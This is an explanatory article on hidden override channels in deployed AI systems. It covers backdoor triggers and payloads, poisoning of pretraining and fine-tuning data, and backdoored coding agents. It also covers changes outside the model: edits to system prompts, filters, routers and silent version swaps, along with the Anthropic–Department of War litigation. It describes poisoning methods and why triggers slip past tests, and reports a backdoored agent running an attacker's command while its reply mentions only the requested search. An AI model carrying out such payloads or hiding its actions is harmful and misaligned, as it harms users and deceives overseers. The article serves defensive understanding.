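# Hidden override pathways and backdoors in deployed AI systems

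## What is a backdoor in an AI system, and what else can override one?

A backdoor in an AI system is a hidden rule that changes the system's behaviour only when an input meets a secret condition. The word comes from computer security, where it means a covert way past a login or an encryption scheme. An image classifier with a backdoor might read every road sign correctly except a stop sign with a certain sticker on it. A language model with a backdoor might answer honestly unless the question contains a particular phrase.

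A deployed AI system consists of *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, and ordinary software, which includes the program that uses the weights to produce answers and whatever the operator has built on top. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same division and notes that an attacker can tamper with either part. Tampered code is an old problem that programmers have tools for. Tampered weights are harder to deal with because they contain no readable instruction such as "if this phrase appears, do that". A backdoor is one kind of *override channel*, which is any route through the weights or the software by which someone can change what a deployed system does.

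### A small example: capital cities

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless backdoor small enough to understand in full. Khilar fine-tuned small open language models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, to name capital cities. Users often include a guess in their question, so the training examples did too. For example, someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds that they think it is Quito, and the model learns to answer Lima anyway.

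Khilar then *poisoned* the training data, which means planting examples so that a model learns something its owner did not intend. Each planted example began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and had a target answer that agreed with whatever the user had guessed. The finished model outputs "Lima" for the plain question but "Quito" when the phrase comes before it.

The phrase is the *trigger*, and the behaviour it switches on, here agreeing with a wrong guess, is the *payload*. The *trigger rule* is the test the model has learned for deciding whether an input counts as a trigger, and it may accept more than the exact phrase. Khilar also trained the models on decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but come with honest answers, so that a model could not simply learn to agree after any odd prefix. Without that kind of training, learned trigger rules tend to be loose,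 unlike a password check in ordinary software, which requires an exact match. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the payload, and that in some models a single fragment of the phrase was enough.

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar's working backdoors scored close to 1.00 on 96 triggered prompts. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88 on 96 untriggered prompts, roughly the same as it would have been without the backdoor. Khilar's models are *test models*, deliberately built with a hidden behaviour so that researchers can score methods for finding it. They have at most half a billion parameters (individual weights) and do one artificial task, so they illustrate the mechanism well but are weak evidence of how a large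 commercial model would behave.

### Why an ordinary accuracy test misses the rule

Suppose the owner of the capitals model tests it before putting it to use. It gets about 88 questions in 100 right, the same as a version without the hidden rule. The dozen wrong answers are all ordinary mistakes, because no test question began with "Quartz ledger:", and nobody would write one that did without already knowing the phrase.

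The owner is unlikely to find the trigger by luck. Most of Khilar's experiments use a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words), and the trigger is four tokens long, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of that length. Trying them all at a million per second would take around 185,000 years. Looseness in the trigger rule would shorten the search, perhaps by a lot, but the owner also doesn't know how long the phrase is or what misbehaviour to watch for.

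The same point holds for any trigger that is rare in the test data. If a share *p* of inputs carry the trigger, a test of *n* independently drawn inputs contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one triggered input in a million and a test of ten thousand, this probability is 99 per cent. In the other 1 per cent of tests, the owner would most likely see one strange answer, and the accuracy score would change by a hundredth of a percentage point.

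Attackers have good reason to keep *p* low. According to the documentation for TrojAI, a US government research programme on these attacks, a trigger must be rare in the system's normal surroundings, or test data or everyday use would set it off and raise suspicion. Ideally, the attacker can also insert the trigger at will. If not, it can occur naturally, but only when the attacker wants the payload.

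The formal definition that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave for image classifiers builds the accuracy test into the attack. They imagine a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result only if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches some threshold *a\**. Let *P*(*x*) equal 1 when image *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The malicious trainer then has two goals:

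1. On the customer's test images, accuracy is at least *a\**.
2. Whenever *P*(*x*) = 1, the network's answer differs from the one an honestly trained network would give.

The first condition is that the network passes the customer's acceptance test. A backdoor attack succeeds only if the network passes, so passing is weak evidence that a network has no backdoor.

Gu and colleagues showed that a single network can classify clean images accurately and still misclassify those containing a trigger. It would be easier to use one network to read the image, another to look for the trigger, and a final stage to choose between their answers. But the customer has fixed the network's structure in advance, so the trainer can only choose the numbers that go in it. Their road-sign network without a backdoor classified 90.0 per cent of clean images correctly. A version with a yellow square as its trigger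 classified 89.3 per cent correctly, and misclassified 90.3 per cent of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

In another version, whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, overall average accuracy dropped by only about three points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. An owner might have noticed this by comparing the accuracy for each class with that of a network without the backdoor, but most customers who outsource training don't have one.

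### Early history

Neural network backdoors predate today's language models. Geigel (2013) described a "neural network Trojan", made with a compromised dataset and modified code, in which the weights carried a malicious payload and a specific input caused the system to interpret that data as the payload. This attack required tampering with both the weights and the software, while *BadNets*, four years later, required tampering only with the weights. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) credit *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

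Gu and colleagues also retrained their backdoored American traffic-sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user of a downloaded model might. Later work has returned to this kind of test many times. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish images and 61.6 per cent on images with the old trigger, whereas a network retrained the same way from a clean model scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent on the same two sets, so part of the backdoor had survived the change of task. Researchers have since planted backdoors outside image recognition. TrojAI describes an agent for a boxing video game that fights normally until the trigger appears and then tries to get hit.

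### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, adversarial examples and malware

Several other weaknesses look like backdoors because they also make a system do something its owner did not want after an unusual input. You can tell them apart by asking who introduced the weakness and when.

| | Who put the weakness there | When | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Someone with influence over the training or the weights | Before use | The trigger |
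| Malicious code in a model file | Someone who could alter the file | Before use | Often just loading the file |
| Adversarial example | Nobody; honest training left it | During training, by accident | An input altered to exploit the flaw |
| Jailbreak | Nobody; the restrictions have gaps | During development, by accident | A prompt designed to get round the restrictions |
| Prompt injection | Nobody on purpose; the application mixes trusted and untrusted text | When the developer designs the application | Instructions hidden in or added to that text |

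Malicious code is the easiest threat to distinguish from a backdoor in the model itself. An attacker can hide a program in a model file or its attached data, and the program runs on the host computer when someone loads the model. The model's answers may still be good. Microsoft notes that malware scanners are the first line of defence against such code. These scanners can miss a poisoned model because its code can be entirely clean.

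Adversarial examples are closer to backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a model gets it wrong. Other researchers had already designed stickers that made a network with no backdoor misread a stop sign, but they had to search for a pattern that the network happened to be vulnerable to. The *BadNets* attacker picks any sticker and trains the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models, and they expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs. They reasoned that neural networks are partly meant to recognise some property of an input and treat such inputs differently, so a defence can't simply forbid this behaviour.

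A *jailbreak* is a prompt a user writes to get around the restrictions on a model's output, for instance by persuading it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Prompt injection* exploits the way applications combine text from different sources. A developer typically puts standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, before everything else the model reads, and an attacker adds competing instructions further down. The attacker can be a user who types the instructions (direct injection) or a third party who leaves them in a web page or document that the model will later read (indirect injection). Jailbreaks and prompt injection both work on a model that nobody has tampered with.

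The categories can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning that makes a word or phrase act as a universal jailbreak, so that anyone who types it gets past the model's restrictions. This is a backdoor whose payload is the loss of those restrictions, because someone put the weakness there during training, even though it looks like an ordinary jailbreak to the user. Patching individual prompts won't remove the weakness.

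According to the same taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. This is a helpful rule of thumb but a little too strict, because if the trigger occurs naturally, as TrojAI allows, the attacker can plant the rule and wait for the trigger to appear.

### Where an override channel can sit

An override channel can be in the model's weights, in the surrounding software, or in the supplier's power to change either of them later. The capitals model's channel was in its weights, so copying the weights file to another computer also copies the hidden rule, whatever program runs the model there.

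The surrounding software could produce the same behaviour from a model with no backdoor in its weights. An operator might add a line to the system prompt telling the model to agree with the user whenever a message opens with "Quartz ledger:". A few lines of ordinary code could check each message and replace the answer. The rule could also be in the input or output filters, or in the routing software that decides which of several models handles a request. Someone asking about Peru would get Lima and Quito exactly as before, and an inspector who checked every weight would find nothing wrong.

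Buyers often get a model from a vendor or a public repository, and TrojAI warns that someone could modify it while the vendor stores it or on its way to the user. When the supplier instead runs the model on its own machines and customers reach it over the internet, the supplier can replace the weights, the system prompt or a filter overnight, so a customer's earlier tests may not apply to the current system. Even an honest supplier has this ability, as does anyone who breaks into its systems.

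Many override channels aren't secret, and a system that nobody could correct or update would have its own problems. A channel is *disclosed* if the people it affects know it exists, and *hidden* if they don't. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a disclosed backdoor for law enforcement. In 2003 someone tried to add a hidden backdoor to the Linux operating system, using a two-line change that looked like a routine permission check but granted full control.

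An override can be disclosed only in part, or to some people and not others. A company may tell its customers that a system prompt exists but keep the text secret, and a supplier may know of a rule that its customer has never heard of. Hidden overrides are not always hostile. Developers sometimes plant a secret trigger as a fingerprint so that they can later recognise a copy of their own model. This fingerprint works like any other backdoor, but most people would not mind its payload.

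An outsider's access determines what they can check. With *white-box access*, an inspector can read the model's weights and watch its internal activity as it runs. With *black-box access*, the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs. (Vassilev and colleagues use these terms differently, to describe how much an attacker knows.) White-box access makes new kinds of search possible, and Khilar could often read part of the trigger directly from the weights. But it covers only the model. Someone who has closely studied downloaded weights may still know nothing about the system prompt, filters and routing on a supplier's servers, or about which version of the weights those servers are running.

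## How do backdoors get into a model, and has one been found in use?

Several people or groups can influence a language model before anyone uses it. In *pretraining*, its developer trains it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly copied from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes it into an assistant or an *agent* (a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer). Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish them, so a user may download a version that someone else has altered and republished. Anyone with a web browser can try to influence pretraining. Influencing the later stages requires more access but gives much more precise control over what the model learns.

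### Text on the public web

The people with the least access are those who only post text online. They never touch the developer's systems, and they can't tell which pages a developer will collect or keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, which is leaving comments under other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and split the comment's journey into three steps. The page must have a comment section, and 3.4 per cent did. The comment must still be there after software has stripped the page down to plain text, which happened 71.9 per cent of the time. The page must then get through the filters that remove junk, non-English and low-quality text, and about 5.5 per cent did. Multiplying these together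 gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or roughly one page in 750.

Graf and colleagues worked on stored copies of pages and posted nothing. Their 3.4 per cent is probably too high, because a site can have a comment section and still require a login or delete spam. But 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is a lot of text, given that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Other routes worked less well. Text planted in online adverts never reached the training data, because it doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers save. A developer can also remove some poison by having another model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed crude poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

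### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its pretraining data, often 0.1 per cent. Bigger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if this were true. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch.

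The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times.

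The payload was harmless gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce after the trigger phrase. Gibberish is easy to measure in a model fresh from pretraining, whereas a payload such as insecure code usually can't be measured until the model has been fine-tuned. Souly and colleagues used 300 test passages to compare the *perplexity* of the model's continuations (how unpredictable the text is, token by token) with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. One hundred poisoned documents did not work at any model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training, at every size.

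To see what this implies, let *D* be the number of tokens in the training data, *L* the average length of a poisoned document and *f* the fraction of the data that an attacker must control. The attacker then needs

*N* = *fD* / *L*

documents, which grows in step with *D*. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If *f* were 0.1 per cent, the attacker would need about 7,100 of them for the 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 for the 13-billion one. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for both. That is 0.0035 per cent of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the larger one's.

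So the attacker's work stays about the same as models grow, while the number of places to plant text increases. Filtering also has to be extremely good. If a filter catches 99 per cent of 25,000 poisoned documents, 250 are left.

If a web comment has a 0.13 per cent chance of getting into the training data, getting 250 in would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage that, but nobody has shown that 250 comments would have the same effect as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Graf and colleagues' test comments averaged fewer than 40 words. The documents were far longer and contained long runs of gibberish, which quality filters are supposed to remove.

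In other settings too, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their percentage of the training data. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from partway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers mostly struggle to get any text into the training data at all, and that the number of documents is a smaller obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

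Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide a useful check on the figure of 250 in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tested a dangerous payload, in which an agent runs a command chosen by the attacker, and took their models through the whole training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, and then trained each one as an agent on clean data only. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the payload appeared at least once. With a trigger made of ordinary-looking text, the success rate was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5 per cent even for the largest model.

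When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the largest model's score with the rare string fell to 1.4 per cent, in a single training run. These documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. About the same amount of planted text reliably made raw models produce gibberish but only occasionally got a finished agent to run a command. I would therefore not treat 250 as the number of documents a backdoor generally needs.

 

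An attacker who can reach many agents may still be content with a low success rate, because one response can be enough.

### Fine-tuning data

Khilar's capital-city models got their hidden rule during fine-tuning. Developers usually choose fine-tuning data themselves and keep it private, so an attacker needs a way to tamper with it. Staff could do this, as could contractors who write or rate examples, or anyone who publishes a dataset that a developer downloads and trusts. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate a contractor, but there has been less research on how practical this is than on poisoning the web.

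In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Such services are designed to let customers train a model on their own data, although each customer can normally change only their own copy of the model.

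### Published models and coding agents

Someone who publishes a model has far more control than someone who slips text into another developer's training data. The publisher chooses all the training examples and the training method, and can test the backdoor before release. The publisher doesn't need to break into anything but does have to persuade people to download the model, and can't choose who downloads it or what software they run it in.

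In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. With a poisoned dataset, a developer trains the backdoor into the model without knowing it. A poisoned checkpoint already has the backdoor in its weights when the developer or user downloads it.

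*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month that shares three authors with the Microsoft warning, measured how well a poisoned checkpoint can work. A coding agent runs in a loop: the model asks for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and a surrounding program called the *harness* carries it out and returns the result to the model. The payload can therefore be an action on the user's machine. The user's request can be innocent, because the trigger may be in a file that the agent opens along the way.

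Syros and colleagues tested two open models in three harnesses, with payloads that stole data, tampered with the system or destroyed files. The highest attack success rate was 96.2 per cent. In one illustration, the agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search the user asked for, and its final reply mentions only the search. Some of the backdoored models also beat the clean original on standard benchmarks, so a user comparing scores would have had good reason to pick them. The attack took more work than backdooring a chat model, because simple poisoning made the models worse at coding. Syros and colleagues expect the effort to fall as tools improve.

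Planting a backdoor doesn't require training either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a network, could plant one in a capable agent model.

Anyone who can modify a model's weights file could insert a backdoor, even after training has finished. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide this access. Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed, as are those that download someone else's.

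### Phrases, topics, styles and dates

A rare fixed phrase is in principle the easiest kind of trigger to defend against, because it looks odd. A developer can search the training data for strange strings, and an operator can screen them out of the inputs, though real data also contains many harmless ones.

A defender has much less to look for when the trigger is ordinary text. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the more successful trigger was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's computers. The backdoor responded about as often to paths of this kind that weren't in the poisoned data as to those that were. An operator can't remove file paths from an agent's input without making the agent much less useful. The attacker doesn't have to send anything, because the victim's own request contains the trigger.

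Earlier research reviewed by Souly and colleagues has also used sentence structure, writing style, punctuation and references to events after a model's release as triggers. They note that a trigger based on a writing feature could target a social group whose members tend to write in a similar way. Members of that group could activate the payload without knowing a secret phrase or doing anything unusual.

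A large test may set off a backdoor many times if its trigger is a topic or style rather than a rare phrase. But the average score will hide the bad answers unless someone thinks to score that topic or style separately. There are too many topics to try them all, and some will score differently by chance or for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

When the trigger is a date, the timing of the test also matters. Pogorelec gives the example of a backdoor that a change of date could activate during a routine task. Tests run before that date can all miss the backdoor, however many questions they contain, unless the testers give the system a false date. The attacker may have left long before the payload appears.

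### What has turned up in real models

The clearest example of a trigger in a publicly released model comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English language models that researchers at Inria, the French national computing institute, released in 2025. The researchers openly planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. One is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch to German.

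Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon to study what a trigger does inside a model. They chose it because its payload, a change of language, is easy to measure and harmless, whereas training in a harmful payload can worsen a model's behaviour even without the trigger. The French trigger worked 98.9 per cent of the time. It still worked at least 96 per cent of the time in four of the five other possible word orders, and 69.8 per cent of the time with the words fully reversed. The German trigger gave inconsistent results, which they attributed to the small amount of German in the training data. Gaperon's developers had full control of the training, so the model is good evidence that a trigger can last from pretraining to public release, but little evidence about whether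 an outsider could have planted one.

A result about DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is harder to interpret. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Without such a mention, 19 per cent of its answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45 per cent of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the published weights on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot be the cause.

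This behaves like a backdoor triggered by a topic, but there is no evidence that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these users. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply could unintentionally give it negative associations with certain subjects, which then affect its code. In a related effect called *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. The added details could also have affected the code simply by making the prompt longer or stranger.

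The small size of the effect is weak evidence of an accident. Deliberately planted triggers often work more than 90 per cent of the time, while this one, if it is one, added about eight percentage points. But a saboteur might prefer a small effect because it is hard to notice. An auditor who already suspected the word "Tibet" would need about 400 answers with it and 400 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. An auditor with no particular word in mind would need to repeat the comparison for every topic on a long list, with a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

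Governments have also started to test foreign models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate models from rival countries, including for possible backdoors. That September CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Under a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These results show serious weaknesses to prompt injection and jailbreaking, but they don't show whether any of the models has a backdoor.

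As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a malicious trigger in a widely used model. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique, but this doesn't cover poisoned data or poisoned checkpoints. The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence against widespread, clumsy attacks, which users would probably have noticed by now, but much weaker evidence against careful ones. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built did about as well as clean models on capability tests, and without the trigger they produced the payload in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

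## Which controls sit outside the model, and who holds them?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change its replies without poisoning the model, using the ordinary software between a user's message and the answer.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot which savings account pays the most interest. A typical system handles the message like this, although products differ in the order and many skip a step:

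1. An input filter reads the message and may block it or change part of it.
2. A router picks the model that will answer.
3. The application builds the prompt. It puts the system prompt first, then perhaps the earlier conversation and some documents it has looked up, and then the customer's question.
4. The model reads all of this as one long text and writes a reply, token by token.
5. An output filter reads the reply and may stop it or replace some of it.

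Let *x* be the customer's message, *s* the text that the application adds, *f* and *g* the input and output filters, and *M* the model that the router picks. Then

reply = *g*(*M*(*s*, *f*(*x*))).

The customer chooses *x* and sees the reply. The weights determine only how *M* responds to a given text. If someone at the bank wanted the chatbot to recommend the bank's own account every time, they could add a sentence to *s*, write a filter *g* that deletes the names of rival banks, or have the router send questions about savings to a model trained to sell.

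The supplier can also put a new model behind the old name, which replaces *M* itself.

The bank usually writes the system prompt, while the model's supplier decides when to replace a model version and often runs its own filters and router. At either company, an employee with the right permissions may be able to change one of these controls alone.

### Grok's instructions

A system prompt is the easiest of these controls to change. It is plain text, so an edit takes minutes, doesn't require retraining the model and reaches every user at once.

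On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball and television. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI's statement did not name the person or quote the instruction.

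xAI then started to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It also promised extra checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Many people on X noticed this change within hours because it affected conversations about unrelated topics. A more careful instruction would have slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa, and users could easily have blamed the training data. By xAI's own account, the change had no protective purpose, since it broke the company's policies.

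Publishing the prompt lets outsiders criticise the official text, but they still have to trust that xAI's servers send the model this text and add nothing to it. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI traced to an update to the code around the bot that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying model.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

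In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start a sentence, reach the name and stop with an error message. A handful of other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier invented serious accusations against both men, and Hood had threatened to sue its developer, OpenAI, in 2023.

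People who used OpenAI's models through its API had no trouble with the same names, so the block was almost certainly a filter in the ChatGPT product rather than part of the models.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could write the name again within days. Several other names stayed blocked. OpenAI did not publish a list, so users found them by trial and error.

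The filter on Hood's and Turley's names was probably meant to keep ChatGPT from repeating libels about them. But it also affected everyone else with those names, and users soon showed that an outsider could exploit it by hiding a blocked name in a picture, which made ChatGPT break off its answer.

Anyone who typed one of these names could see something was wrong because the reply stopped in the middle. A filter that replaced the name with "a local politician" would have been much harder to spot.

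### Routing to another model

Routers mostly save money by sending easy questions to a cheaper model, but they can also greatly change a product's quality. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. The router failed for part of the first day. Neither model's weights had changed, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

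On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that a router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old boy had sued the company over his suicide.

Later that month, subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that some replies came in a different style. They complained that OpenAI was switching models without notice. The head of ChatGPT then confirmed that the company was testing the new router. The router chose a model for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

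OpenAI intended the routing to be protective and had disclosed the policy in advance, but users still could not easily tell when it applied to them. Regular users noticed it because they knew GPT-4o's style well. A newcomer would have had nothing to compare the replies with. An auditor could also have missed it by testing GPT-4o only with calm questions, which the router did not redirect.

Anthropic built a similar rule into Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Masnick (2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of the company's more restricted Mythos model with extra safeguards. If the system flagged a risk that a user might do something harmful, it switched that user to an earlier model.

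### A new version under the old name

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas. The name on the screen stayed the same, but users noticed within days and posted examples. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April, as the fastest way to limit the damage, and then took about a day to bring back the previous version.

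OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The company had meant to improve the product, so this was an accident. A smaller shift, confined to one subject, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Business customers can often pay for a dated version of the model that the supplier promises not to change. They have to take this promise on trust, and it lasts only until the supplier retires that version.

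Someone other than the supplier may also decide to cut off access to a model. Masnick reports that in June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after releasing them, because the Trump administration had placed export controls on both. The government acted after Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told it about a jailbreak.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In all of these cases, the supplier ran the model itself. It is less clear how much control a supplier keeps when it hands over a model and cannot reach it afterwards, but will train the next version. Two American courts considered such a case in 2026 and reached opposite results.

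The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special line of models called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed much military and intelligence work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

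In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, asked for a contract that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

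The Department's technical argument came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. It cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", as the appeals court put it in an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the Department would be running a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

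An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. According to Lin's order, nobody disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

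Anthropic said that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in the Department's systems, and Lin found its evidence on this point unrebutted. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Department or one of its main contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what anyone asks it. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could cut the public off from Fable 5 because people were using it through a service that Anthropic controlled.

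Anthropic also could not control or observe Claude Gov through filters. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during a conversation, but Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. This monitor could not affect the model or send its scores to Anthropic. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban on the two prohibited uses and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

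The remaining possibility was a new version. According to the order, Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

The government changed its position as this evidence came in. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was describing the threat in its briefs as a "poisoned" new version, and in one brief it said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

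Lin treated these shifting reasons as a sign that the official explanation was a pretext. The later argument is still the better one, because a new version arrives fully trained and the Department cannot read its weights to see what Anthropic has taught it. Lin pointed out that the Department had not explained in its record why its own testing would fail to catch hidden biases. It could have drawn part of the explanation from research on backdoors, since the testers use realistic prompts, which are unlikely to contain a rare trigger.

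But the same worry applies to any supplier of a large model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and Lin observed that many defence software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update. In her view, the only difference was that Anthropic had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

On 27 August 2026, in the California case, Lin set aside the designation made under the older of the two laws, section 3252 of the military code. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read it as covering covert acts and hacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms.

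She also ruled, partly on the evidence of the Department's own conduct, that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. In February Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative, to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant the company was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

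The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Act is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design, production or maintenance, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

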